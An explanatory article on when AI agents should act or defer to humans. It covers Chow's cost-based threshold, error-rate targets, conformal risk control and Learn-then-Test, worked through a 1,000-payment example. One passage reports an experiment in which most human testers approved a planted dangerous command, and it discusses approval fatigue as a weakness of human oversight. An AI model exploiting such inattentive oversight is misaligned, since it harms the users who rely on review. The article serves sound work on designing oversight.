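# Setting abstention thresholds for AI agents: Chow's cost-based rule and fixed error-rate targets

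## When an agent should act and when it should hand over

An abstention threshold is the level of risk above which an automated system stops deciding a case itself and passes it to a person or some other fallback. Machine-learning models ordinarily return an answer for every input, even when they are likely to be wrong. In 1970, C. K. Chow published a rule for when a classifier should withhold its answer. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) surveys the field that grew out of such work. Practitioners speak of rejecting, abstaining, escalating or deferring, and by all of these they mostly mean that the system withholds its answer or action and hands the case over.

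The choice between acting and handing over matters more for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by running code, sending messages or moving money, than for models that only answer questions. A person can ignore a wrong answer, but an agent's mistake may take effect before anyone has looked at it. *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of code that overwrites critical records and transactions that send funds to the wrong place. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) points out that every tool call or committed change involves an implicit decision not to ask for guidance. An agent that never asks will repeat its errors at scale, but asking every time would save people no work.

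### Error probability and calibration

The error probability is the chance that the action an agent proposes on a given case is wrong. The agent defers when this probability is above a threshold. Many systems report confidence instead, which is one minus the error probability, so 95% confidence corresponds to an error probability of 5%.

An agent's stated probabilities are calibrated when they match observed frequencies, so about 10% of the cases to which it assigns a 10% chance of error should turn out wrong. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, add that calibrated estimates can still be uninformative. Suppose 54 of every 1,000 payments an agent proposes are wrong. If the agent assigns each one a 5.4% chance of being wrong, it is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates don't help in choosing which payments to check. Useful estimates must also separate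 risky cases from safe ones.

Designers also cannot assume that a model is well calibrated. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred the confidence of eight language models from their behaviour and compared it with each model's actual accuracy. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and test condition (66%).

Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish two reasons a model may make mistakes, and both apply to agents. A case can be ambiguous, such as an invoice that fits two suppliers with nearly the same name, or it can be unlike anything in the model's training data, such as an invoice in a format the company has never received. A threshold on error probability helps with unfamiliar invoices only if the agent's estimate of that probability rises for them, and many common confidence scores don't measure how unusual an input is.

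### A thousand payments

In this illustrative example, an agent proposes 1,000 payments for a company. Its error probabilities are calibrated, and the payments fall into five bands, from A (the safest) to E. A human review costs 5 euros and a wrong payment costs 100 euros. We assume for now that reviewers catch every error. In each row, the last three columns show the result if the agent acts on that band and all safer ones, and defers the rest.

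| Band | Payments | Error probability | Wrong payments in the band | Coverage | Wrong payments made | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 0.5% | 3 | 60% | 3 | 0.5% |
| B | 200 | 3% | 6 | 80% | 9 | 1.1% |
| C | 100 | 10% | 10 | 90% | 19 | 2.1% |
| D | 60 | 25% | 15 | 96% | 34 | 3.5% |
| E | 40 | 50% | 20 | 100% | 54 | 5.4% |

Coverage is the share of cases on which the agent acts. Selective risk is the error rate among those cases. If the agent acts on bands A and B, it makes 800 payments and gets 9 wrong, so its selective risk is 9/800, or about 1.1%. When some errors are more serious than others, selective risk is the average loss on those cases instead.

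Selective risk rises as coverage increases. An agent that makes only the safest payments will have a very low selective risk but leave most of the work to people. Each further band it handles adds more errors per payment than the one before. Bands D and E together contain a tenth of the payments but 35 of the 54 errors.

The threshold sets the highest risk of error the agent will accept on any payment it makes alone, whereas selective risk is the average across all the payments it makes. An agent that acts on bands A to D has a selective risk of 3.5%, even though some of its payments have a one in four chance of being wrong, because the many safe payments in band A hold the average down.

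### Two ways of drawing the line

One way to choose the threshold is Chow's rule, under which the agent defers when the expected cost of acting exceeds the cost of deferring. In the simplest case, the threshold is the deferral cost divided by the error cost, which here is 5 divided by 100, or 5%. The agent therefore makes the payments in bands A and B and sends the other 200 to a reviewer.

The other way is to set a target error rate, for instance that no more than 2% of the payments the agent makes alone may be wrong, and then find the threshold that lets the agent act as often as possible within it. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) calls this search the field's central calibration problem. The designer doesn't know the error counts beforehand, so they are estimated from a calibration set, a stock of past cases with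 known outcomes. In the table, if the designer keeps each band whole, a 2% target again stops the agent after band B, because adding C would raise selective risk to 2.1%.

The two methods agree here by coincidence. With a target of 2.5%, the agent would also make the payments in band C, where the error probability is twice what the cost rule allows.

The two methods start from different numbers but produce the same kind of policy. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) prove that, when the true probabilities are known, the best policy under either method is to act when the expected loss on a case is below a cut-off and defer when it is above. Cases exactly at the cut-off may be decided at random. The paper proves the same for a designer who starts from a minimum coverage, as a company might if its staff could review only 100 payments (the agent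 would then act on bands A to C).

An error-rate target also needs a denominator. The 9 wrong payments in bands A and B are 1.1% of the payments the agent makes and 0.9% of all 1,000. Kiyani and colleagues count only the cases in which support would have materially improved the result, and limit the share of those in which the agent acts alone. If the reviewer catches every error, there are 54 such payments, and the agent acts alone on 9 of them, or 17%. A target of "under 2%" could therefore describe very different agents unless the designer specifies the denominator.

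### What deferring costs

Assuming that a review costs five euros and never fails is a simplification, because real deferrals take up the attention of a person who may have other agents to deal with. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) model several agents that share one human, who is only sometimes available and can answer one question at a time. They assign separate costs to interrupting the person, to the time spent answering, and to every period in which a task stays unfinished. A question that an agent could have settled by searching its own records may hold up another agent's question that only the human can answer. The right time to ask therefore depends on the whole queue, and Wang and colleagues prove that no ranking computed agent by agent is optimal. In their simulations, a policy that estimated how much pairs of tasks delay each other cut total cost by 18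 to 31% on average compared with three standard rules for when to ask.

Human reviewers also make mistakes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who were using its coding agent. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and the refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, so the fallback need not be a person. Anthropic had a stake in the result because it was replacing the prompts with that check. The testers also had less reason to be careful than an engineer at work, because they were not working on their own projects. However, Anthropic also found that ordinary users approve 97% of permission prompts. It still advises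 people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, watched 36 people oversee a coding agent that sometimes produced code with a hidden defect. Participants readily noticed faults that made a check fail, but they often missed the hidden defect while feeling highly confident. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity have both called approval fatigue, the habit of confirming prompts without reading them, a core vulnerability. It also cites Microsoft's argument to a US government consultation that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers. If that is right, an agent that defers too often makes each review less useful.

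*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) defines the cost of deferring as the cost of the review plus the expected cost of the reviewer's mistakes. Suppose the company's reviewer gives the right verdict on 95% of payments. Since a mistake costs as much as 20 reviews, a deferral then costs 1 review plus 5% of 20, or 2 reviews, and the cost-based threshold rises from 5% to 10%.

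Yu and colleagues also prove that handing over a group of cases raises accuracy only if the reviewer is right more often than the model on that group. The agent is right 77.5% of the time on bands C to E together, so this reviewer helps there. On band B the agent is right 97% of the time, so sending those payments to the reviewer would add errors. Yu and colleagues tested their formula for the break-even point on a model that predicts when the Columbia River becomes too warm for salmon. The formula gave a break-even reviewer accuracy of about 93%, and the test result was between 90% and 95%.

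Handing over can also fail because help comes too late. In December 2025 a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they occasionally request a confirmation check. According to Waymo's *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday, but so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and in some cases cars waiting in the road for delayed responses added to the congestion. SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, the county transportation authority's account of a later hearing, reports that at least three Waymo vehicles hindered emergency services and that one delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. The episode also shows that many requests for help can arrive together, because whatever makes one case hard may make many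 others hard at the same time.

Timing matters within a single task too. Lin and colleagues observe that two agents may face the same risk of failure even though one can still recover by asking a quick question and the other has already taken an irreversible step. For example, a review of a payment is most useful before the money leaves the account.

### When the cost of an error is not a given

The table assumes that every wrong payment costs 100 euros and that everyone concerned agrees on this figure. Few designers have such a figure. The error cost may be unknown, for example because the company has made few wrong payments and can say only that one costs between 20 and 2,000 euros. It may also be heavy-tailed, meaning that rare extreme values account for much of the average or even make it infinite. Most misdirected payments come back after a phone call, but one may go to a fraudster and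 empty the account.

The cost of an error may also be disputed, since a bank, a merchant and a customer who disagree about whether a purchase was an error are unlikely to agree on its cost. A bank may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorized, and PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026) describes a discussion among payments specialists of how banks could verify what shoppers had delegated to software. Wagman's *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (2026) distinguishes permission to spend from permission to judge.

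Which way of setting the threshold suits an agent whose error costs are unknown, heavy-tailed or disputed? There are three main views:

- **State the costs.** The designer should write down what an error and a deferral cost, however roughly, and derive the threshold from them.
- **Fix the error rate.** The designer should decide how large a share of errors is acceptable and calibrate the threshold on past cases to stay within it.
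- **Use both.** The designer should set firm limits for the gravest errors and let costs decide the remaining cases.

Working systems already combine different kinds of rules. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an escalation rule under which an agent hands over when its estimated chance of success falls below a threshold. The agent also hands over, regardless of that estimate, when the action is irreversible or would exceed a spending limit.

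## The case for stating the costs: Chow's rule

Chow (1957) developed the cost-based rule in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* for machines that read print, such as numerals in magnetic ink on cheques. Print deteriorates and the reading equipment adds noise, so a worn character may resemble two different ones. The machine therefore needs the option of rejecting it. Chow assigned a loss to every combination of true character and machine decision, including rejection, so some mistakes could carry a larger loss than others. Reading a four as an asterisk, for instance, may be less serious than reading it as a nine.

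Chow treated these losses as "a datum of the problem", which the designer has before building anything. He proved that the machine minimizes its average loss by making the decision with the lowest expected loss for each character. He also solved the problem of minimizing errors when the designer fixes the share of characters the machine may reject. Shekhar, Ghavamzadeh and Javidi (2019), in *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate*, credit Chow with both results but note that his proof for a fixed rejection rate relied on an unstated continuity assumption.

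Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, wrote the threshold as a ratio of costs and worked out how errors fall as rejections rise. *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (Agrawala, 1977), an anthology of early work in the field, reprints both papers.

### The rule for a single payment

Suppose an agent is about to make a payment that has probability p of being wrong. A wrong payment costs L, and handing the payment to a reviewer costs c. The expected cost of acting is then p × L, and the cost of deferring is c. Deferring is cheaper when

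p × L > c, or equivalently p > c / L.

The threshold is therefore c / L. If p is exactly at the threshold, the two choices cost the same.

In the running example, where a wrong payment costs as much as 20 reviews, this gives the 5% threshold. A payment in band B has a 3% chance of being wrong, so making it has an expected cost of 0.6 reviews. Deferring costs one review, so the agent should make the payment. For a payment in band C, the chance is 10% and the expected cost is 2 reviews, so the agent should defer.

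The total cost is the sum of the costs of the individual payments, so choosing the lower-cost option for each payment gives the lowest total, as long as one decision doesn't change the cost of another. That condition fails when several agents are waiting for the same person. The table gives all costs in reviews.

| Agent acts on | Wrong payments made | Cost of errors | Cost of deferrals | Total cost |
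|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| A | 3 | 60 | 400 | 460 |
| A and B | 9 | 180 | 200 | 380 |
| A to C | 19 | 380 | 100 | 480 |
| A to D | 34 | 680 | 40 | 720 |
| Everything | 54 | 1,080 | 0 | 1,080 |

Acting on bands A and B is cheapest, at 380 reviews (1,900 euros), against 1,080 for always acting and 1,000 for always deferring.

Chow's formula also allows for a cost or benefit of getting a case right, which it subtracts from both the deferral cost and the error cost. Suppose a correct payment earns a 3-euro discount only if the agent makes it without waiting for a reviewer. The cost of a correct action is then minus 3 euros, and the threshold becomes (5 + 3) / (100 + 3), or 7.8%. A designer who leaves out the benefits of speed will set the threshold too low.

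### When some mistakes are worse than others

The ratio c / L assumes that every mistake causes the same loss. When losses differ, the agent needs a loss table. For example, an invoice could belong to either of two suppliers, Alder and Adler. Alder returns mistaken payments promptly, but Adler returns them only after months of letters. The losses, measured in reviews, might be as follows.

| Invoice belongs to | Pay Alder | Pay Adler | Defer |
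|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 0 | 60 | 1 |
| Adler | 10 | 0 | 1 |

For each possible payment, the agent multiplies the loss in each row by that row's probability and adds the results. It then makes the payment with the lower expected loss, unless deferring has an even lower loss. If the invoice has a 92% chance of belonging to Alder, paying Alder has an expected loss of 8% of 10, or 0.8 reviews, so the agent should pay. If the invoice has a 92% chance of belonging to Adler, paying Adler has an expected loss of 8% of 60, or 4.8 reviews, and paying Alder has an expected loss of 9.2, so the agent should defer. The agent is equally confident in both cases, but the loss from wrongly paying Adler is six times the loss from wrongly paying Alder.

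With these losses, the agent should defer whenever the probability that the invoice is Alder's is between about 1.7% and 90%. If each mistake were as bad as 20 reviews, the range would be symmetric, from 5% to 95%.

Much of the later literature studies the symmetrical version. Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri, in *Learning with Rejection*, derive it for a system that chooses between two answers. They set the cost of an error at 1 and express the deferral cost c as a fraction of that cost. If the first answer has probability η of being right, the more likely answer is wrong with a probability equal to the smaller of η and 1 − η. The system should defer when that probability is at least c, which happens when η is within ½ − c of one half. This band narrows as c rises and disappears when c reaches one half, because a random guess is wrong only half the time.

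Chow found the same limit and generalized it to n possible answers, where a machine should never reject once the threshold exceeds 1 − 1/n. A machine that reads the ten digits would therefore reject characters at a threshold of 80% if they were illegible enough, but none above 90%.

### How errors fall as deferrals rise

As the threshold comes down, the agent defers more cases and makes fewer errors. Chow proved that the rate of exchange between the two is the threshold itself. If E is the error rate and R the rejection rate, both as shares of all cases, then

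dE / dR = −t,

where t is the threshold. The reason is that the next cases to be deferred are always those whose error probability equals the current threshold. At a threshold of 10%, ten more deferrals prevent one error on average.

Preventing each error takes more reviews as the agent defers more bands of payments. If an agent that acts on everything starts deferring band E, 40 reviews prevent 20 errors, or 2 reviews per error. Preventing an error takes 4 reviews in band D, 10 in band C, about 33 in band B and 200 in band A. Since the company considers a wrong payment as costly as 20 reviews, it should review only bands C to E. Chow remarked that in practice, too, removing the last few errors generally took an excessive number of rejections.

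The same paper shows that the threshold limits the error rate. The agent acts only on cases with an error probability of at most t, so selective risk cannot exceed t, whatever the mix of cases. The bound is loose. In the example, it is 5%, while the actual selective risk is 1.1%.

A designer who wants a closer estimate of the error rate can calculate it without checking any payments. Chow derived the error rate from the rejection curve alone, as the integral of the threshold over the rejection rate. In the example, this means adding up the error probabilities of the payments the agent makes, which gives 600 × 0.5% + 200 × 3% = 9 expected errors. Chow saw this as a practical advantage because a machine can count its own rejections, while finding undetected errors takes human inspection.

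The shortcut works only if the probabilities are right. An overconfident agent would predict fewer errors than it makes. Chow suggested comparing a model's predicted trade-off curve with the curve observed on real data, and revising the model if the two differ. That comparison requires someone to find the errors, at least on a sample.

### Reviewers who err and costs that vary

Because a reviewer's mistakes add to the cost of deferring, handing a payment to someone who errs with probability e costs c + e × L. The agent should then defer when

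p × L > c + e × L, or equivalently p − e > c / L.

A review is worth its cost only if it lowers the chance of an error by more than c / L, which here is 5 percentage points.

If the company's reviewer errs on 2% of payments, a deferral costs 1.4 reviews and the threshold is 7%. The agent still acts on bands A and B, because no band lies between 5% and 7%, but the total cost rises from 380 reviews to 460. Deferring every payment would cost 1,400 reviews, more than the 1,080 it would cost to let the agent handle them all.

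The 2% is an average, and reviewers may make more errors on the payments the agent defers to them. Band C might consist largely of invoices that confuse people as much as they confuse the agent. If the reviewer errs on 6% of them, a deferral costs 2.2 reviews and acting costs 2. The agent should then make those payments itself, even though one in ten will be wrong. A company that measures its reviewers' error rate on ordinary payments would miss this.

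The deferral cost can also vary from case to case. Cortes and colleagues write it as c(x), a function of the case x, although they treat it as constant in most of their analysis. Their examples of deferral include further medical tests and passing a caller to a customer representative, neither of which has a single price. If a review costs our company 15 euros at night instead of 5, the threshold at night is 15%, and the agent should make the payments in band C without waiting for help.

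Error costs are likely to vary even more. With a 5-euro review, the threshold is 25% if a mistake would cost 20 euros, 5% if it would cost 100 euros, and 0.25% if it would cost 2,000 euros. A band A payment with 2,000 euros at stake has an error probability of only 0.5%, but its expected loss is 10 euros, so the agent should defer it. A band C payment with 20 euros at stake has an expected loss of 2 euros, so the agent should make it. Under a single 5% threshold based on an average error cost, the agent would wrongly make the first payment and defer the second. When stakes differ, the company must rank payments by expected loss rather than by the agent's confidence alone.

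### Why state the costs?

The rule's main attraction is that it treats like cases alike. Whether the agent makes a payment depends on that payment's risk and what is at stake, not on the other payments in the batch. Suppose the company instead sets an error-rate target, asking the agent to act as often as it can while keeping selective risk at 2%. Bands A and B leave some room under that limit, and the agent could use it by making 87 of the 100 payments in band C, chosen at random, and deferring the other 13, even though those are no riskier than the 87. Franc and colleagues point out that under stated costs a best policy without randomization always exists, because cases at the cut-off cost the same whether the agent acts or defers.

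For the same reason, the threshold doesn't need to change when the workload does. Suppose the company takes on a new client and receives 200 extra payments in band A. If the agent now acted on all of bands A to C, it would make 1,100 payments and get 20 wrong, a selective risk of 1.8%. A 2% target that previously ruled out acting on the whole of band C would now allow it, although each of those payments is as likely to be wrong as before and a mistake costs the same. The agent would be allowed to take bad risks because it had more easy work. Under Chow's rule, it would still defer band C. The threshold should change only if the costs do, for instance if the extra work overloads the reviewers and makes each review more expensive.

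A designer who states the costs also knows the threshold from the start. Shekhar and colleagues observe that when abstaining has a fixed cost, the best decision comes from comparing that cost with the probability of error on each case. If the designer instead limits how often the system may abstain, the designer has to estimate the threshold from data. A company introducing an agent for a new kind of payment may have little such data.

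Finally, stating the costs makes the value judgement explicit. A finance director can dispute the claim that a wrong payment is as bad as 20 reviews, and an auditor can compare it with the records of past mistakes. If the bank starts to recall misdirected payments for free, someone can lower the figure, and the threshold will change accordingly. A designer can apply the resulting threshold in ordinary code outside the model, or state the penalties in the model's prompt and leave the comparison to the model.

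The error cost need not be exact. In the example, the agent acts on bands A and B and defers the rest at any error cost between 50 and about 167 euros. Tucker (1974) notes in *A Study of Character Recognition Using Geometric Moments*, a doctoral thesis on machine reading, that only the ratios between losses matter, so the designer doesn't need to know their absolute size. Doubling both the cost of a review and the cost of an error would leave every decision unchanged.

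### What the rule requires

These advantages depend on calibrated probabilities and usable costs. Chow's rule uses the estimated error probability without correcting it. If an agent assigns a 4% chance of error to payments that are wrong 10% of the time, it will make them all, at an expected cost of 2 reviews each, when deferring each one would have cost 1. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are wrong. Chow acknowledged in 1957 that realistic estimates of the noise in a reading system are usually hard to obtain.

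Cortes and colleagues identify a related problem, which is that a model can be too simple for its scores to pick out the cases that should go to someone else, even when its answers are as good as that kind of model can give. They therefore train a separate function to decide which cases to reject. For an agent, this would mean training a second model to learn which proposed actions to hand over.

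Costs have been difficult to state for almost as long. Tucker complained that researchers had often neglected losses in moving from theory to practice, partly because losses depend so much on the particular problem. Costs are hardest to state when those of errors and deferrals are measured in different units. A hospital's scheduling agent might harm patients when it errs and use up nurses' time when it defers, and there is no standard way to convert one into the other.

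One answer is to ask the people in charge what trade they would accept. Tucker describes an example from the decision theorists Raiffa and Schlaifer. A scientist estimating a physical constant may have no price for an inaccurate estimate, but may be willing to make ten more observations for each unit reduction in squared error. Both losses can then be expressed in observations. Similarly, we could ask our company how many extra reviews it would accept to prevent one wrong payment.

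Tucker also reports that the method requires the exchange rate to stay the same over the whole range of outcomes. A company willing to do 20 reviews to prevent one wrong payment may not have the staff to do 20,000 to prevent 1,000. Shekhar and colleagues study limits on the abstention rate with such situations in mind, where nobody can put a precise cost on a deferral but the number of cases the staff can handle is known.

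Franc and colleagues cite the problem of different units as a reason to consider an error-rate target, which doesn't require the designer to set a deferral cost. The designer must still decide how serious each error is relative to the others, but doesn't have to say how many hours of a nurse's time are worth spending to prevent one.

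## The case for fixing an error rate and calibrating to it

A designer who can't estimate the cost of a deferral can set a limit instead. In *Optimizing Abstaining Classifiers using ROC Analysis*, Pietraszek (2004) simulated classifiers that could abstain and found that the assumed cost of abstaining strongly affected how many cases they left undecided. He concluded that a cost-based rule may be hard to use when that cost has to be estimated, and he proposed two models that don't use it.

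In Pietraszek's bounded-abstention model, the designer caps the share of cases the system may hand over and then minimizes the error cost on the rest. This suits a fallback with limited capacity, such as a team that can review only 100 of the 1,000 payments. In his bounded-improvement model, the designer caps the error cost per decided case and then minimizes deferrals. Pietraszek suggests this model for a medical test that must reach a required level of reliability with as few abstentions as possible.

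A target error rate is the simplest case of bounded improvement, where every error costs the same. In his experiments, Pietraszek expressed the limit as an improvement over the same classifier without abstention. An agent that makes all 1,000 payments gets 5.4% of them wrong, so meeting a 2% limit would mean cutting its error rate by 63%.

Pietraszek chose thresholds by their results on past cases and relied on future cases being similar. But a threshold that only just keeps the error rate within a 2% limit on past payments may well fail to do so on new ones, because the past sample may have contained unusually few errors. Two later procedures, conformal risk control and Learn-then-Test, add a safety margin for this, and there are proofs of what the margin achieves.

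### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a procedure that keeps the expected loss on a new case at or below a target α. For an agent that makes payments, it works as follows:

1. Collect n past cases with known outcomes that played no part in training the agent.
2. Define a loss that never rises as the threshold tightens, and call its largest possible value B. Here a wrong payment that the agent makes counts as 1, and everything else, including a deferral, counts as 0, so B is 1.
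3. For each candidate threshold, work out the average loss R over the n cases.
4. Use the most permissive threshold for which (n/(n+1)) × R + B/(n+1) ≤ α. If no threshold passes, defer everything.

The formula adds one imaginary case with the worst possible loss. Suppose the 1,000 payments in the running example are the calibration set and the target is 2%. If the agent acts on bands A to C, it makes 19 wrong payments. Counting the imaginary case as another wrong payment gives 20/1,001, which is just under 2%, so the threshold meets the target. Including band D gives 35/1,001, or 3.5%, which misses it.

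Chen and Li (2026), in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, express the same rule as a number of permitted errors. That number is (n + 1) times the target, rounded down, minus one. Here 1,001 × 2% is 20.02, so the agent may make up to 19 errors on the calibration set, which is the number in bands A to C.

The proof that one imaginary error is a large enough margin assumes that the past cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The new payment is then equally likely to be any of the 1,001. A designer who could see all 1,001 outcomes could choose a threshold that kept their average loss at or below 2%, so the expected loss on a payment drawn at random from them would also be at most 2%. The designer can't see the new payment's outcome and counts it as an error, which makes the threshold at least as strict. Tightening the threshold never raises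 the loss, so the expected loss on the new payment is still at most 2%.

This guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets the designer might have drawn. Angelopoulos and colleagues calibrated a model that marks tumours in medical images so that it would miss no more than 10% of the tumour on average. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, it missed an average of 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. The average met the target, but many individual splits went over 10%.

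### Learn-then-Test

A company that will calibrate its agent only once may want more than a good average. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat each threshold as a claim to test, much as a medical trial tests a drug. One version of their method has these steps:

1. List the candidate thresholds from strictest to most permissive before looking at the calibration data.
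2. Choose δ, the acceptable chance of approving a threshold that misses the target, for example 5%.
3. Starting with the strictest threshold, calculate how likely it would be to see so few errors if the true error rate were exactly at the target. Approve the threshold if this probability, the p-value, is at most δ.
4. Stop at the first threshold that fails, and use the last one approved.

The table shows both procedures applied to the example with a 2% target. Conformal risk control measures the error rate over all cases here, while Learn-then-Test measures it over only the payments the agent makes.

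| Agent acts on | Wrong payments made | Over all cases, with one error added | Over payments made | p-value for payments made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| A and B | 9 | 1.0% | 1.1% | 4.2% |
| A to C | 19 | 1.998% | 2.1% | 65% |
| A to D | 34 | 3.5% | 3.5% | over 99% |

With δ at 5%, the designer approves band A, then bands A and B together, and stops before approving bands A to C. The nine errors in 800 payments for A and B also give a 95% upper confidence limit of about 1.96% on the true error rate, which is just inside the target.

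Testing the thresholds in a fixed order greatly reduces the amount of data needed. A designer who tests many thresholds is likely to approve a bad one by chance, and the usual remedy is to divide δ by the number of tests. With five candidate thresholds, each p-value would have to be 1% or less, so only band A would pass. A fixed order makes this division unnecessary because the designer can't approve any threshold that misses the target without approving the first such threshold in the list, and the chance of that is at most δ.

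Learn-then-Test therefore guarantees, with at least 95% probability, that the true error rate at the chosen threshold is no more than 2%. The guarantee assumes that the calibration cases are independent draws from the same population as the new ones, which is a slightly stronger assumption than exchangeability. Requiring more confidence reduces coverage. If the company wanted 99% confidence instead of 95%, the agent could act only on band A, and its coverage would fall from 80% to 60%.

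### All cases or acted-on cases

With the same 2% target, the agent can make 900 payments if the error rate is measured over all payments, but only 800 if it is measured over the payments the agent makes. The difference comes partly from the safety margins, but mainly from the denominator. Bands A to C contain 19 errors, which are 1.9% of all 1,000 payments but 2.1% of the 900 that the agent makes.

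The gap between the target and the error rate among submitted answers can be much wider when the agent defers often. Chen and Li trained a language model to solve mathematics problems within a fixed amount of computation and used conformal risk control to decide which answers to submit. On a set of difficult problems, calibrating to a 6.5% target cut wrong submissions from 30.3% of all problems to 5.8%. Right submissions exceeded wrong ones by 10.8 percentage points, so the model answered about 16.6% of the problems correctly and withheld an answer to most of the others. Roughly one in four submitted answers was wrong, so a user who took the 6.5% target as the chance of error in a submitted answer would greatly underestimate it.

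An all-cases target can also loosen when the agent receives work it can't do. Suppose the company adds 1,000 illegible invoices to the example and the agent defers every one. Bands A to D still contain 34 errors, but these are now 1.7% of 2,000 cases, so conformal risk control would allow the agent to act on all four bands. The agent would start making payments with a one in four chance of being wrong, even though nothing about those payments had changed. The error rate among acted-on cases would be 3.5%, because it excludes the deferred invoices.

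The right denominator depends on the purpose. A company that wants to cap the number of errors it must correct has reason to measure the error rate over all cases, provided the mix of work is stable. Someone who receives a payment or an answer from the agent needs to know how often such outputs are wrong, which is the selective risk.

### Why selective risk is harder to control

Tightening the threshold can't increase the number of errors an agent makes, but it can raise selective risk, because the errors are divided by fewer cases. Suppose the 100 payments an agent rates safest include 3 errors and the next 100 include none. Its selective risk is 1.5% if it makes all 200 payments, but 3% if a tighter threshold limits it to the first 100.

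Gu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026) show in *Pause and Reflect* that tightening the threshold never lowers accuracy on the answered cases if, at every level of confidence, wrong answers drop out at a faster rate than right ones. They tested a system that generates several chains of reasoning for each problem, scores them and picks an answer by vote. On a set of school mathematics problems, answering everything gave an accuracy of 87.4%, and withholding fewer than 5% of the answers raised it to 90.1%. The confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well on these problems, but a designer can't assume in advance that they will.

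The problem for conformal risk control becomes clear when the selective-risk target is written as a loss on each case. Keeping selective risk at or below 2% is the same as requiring that

expected errors made − 2% × expected payments made ≤ 0.

Each wrong payment the agent makes adds 0.98 to the left-hand side, and each correct payment subtracts 0.02. If a stricter threshold makes the agent defer a payment that would have been correct, the loss rises from −0.02 to 0, so the last step of the proof, that a stricter threshold never raises the loss, no longer holds. Angelopoulos and colleagues show by example that without this property, their procedure can have an expected loss close to the maximum, however low the target.

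In *LEC*, Wang, Aniri and colleagues (2025) used this rewritten target to derive a counting rule. The designer picks the most permissive threshold at which the number of errors plus one is no more than the target share of accepted cases. Bands A and B pass because their errors plus one come to 10, which is below the limit of 16 (2% of 800). Adding band C raises that count to 20, which exceeds the new limit of 18 (2% of 900), so bands A to C fail. Wang, Aniri and colleagues also proved that the rule keeps selective risk within the target.

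A year later, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), a team with three of the same authors, found in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* that the guarantee doesn't hold. They constructed a population in which the rule, with 25 calibration cases and a 20% target, gives a selective risk of about 20.8%. The excess is small and the calibration set is tiny, but a company that had promised its customers a proven limit would have been wrong to call it proven.

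The oldest repair, from *Conformal Risk Control*, replaces the loss on each case with the worst loss at that threshold or any stricter one. This restores the guarantee, but applied to selective risk it removes all credit for correct payments, so the agent has to defer everything. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes a milder version that makes the same correction to the average loss instead of to each case. It is less conservative, but the guarantee holds only in the limit as the calibration set grows. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) also provides only this kind of guarantee, but its procedure is simple and works on top of an existing language model.

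Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, instead measures how far the threshold moves when one case is removed from the calibration set. If it hardly moves, the original procedure is nearly safe, and the designer can correct for the remaining risk by slightly lowering the target error rate. In an image classification test with 1,000 calibration images and a required accuracy of 90%, the estimated correction was only 0.6 percentage points. Accuracy was very slightly below 90% without the correction and slightly above 90% with it, while Learn-then-Test was much more cautious.

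Angelopoulos estimates the correction by resampling the calibration data, and no proof yet guarantees that estimate. The correction may also be too small for an agent that rarely acts. Wang, Ye and colleagues point out that dividing an excess in the rewritten loss by coverage gives the possible excess in selective risk. An excess of 0.6 points could therefore become 6 points if the agent acts on a tenth of its cases.

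The paper's repaired method starts from a strict threshold shown to be safe on a separate set of cases, then relaxes it by a limited number of cases. On a test of common-sense questions with a 20% error target, one language model answered 67% of the questions at the starting threshold and 78% after the most generous safe extension. Only 7.8% of those answers were wrong, so the method left much of the permitted error unused. Under the flawed counting rule, the same model answered almost everything with 16% wrong, which happened to meet the target but without a valid guarantee. Learn-then-Test also allowed more answers than the repaired method in 51 of 60 comparisons, although its guarantee is different and the methods used different amounts of labelled data.

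For now, Learn-then-Test is a sound default for a company with one fixed agent and a target error rate for the cases it acts on. The guarantee holds even if that rate doesn't fall steadily as the agent abstains more, and the calculation needs little more than a count of errors.

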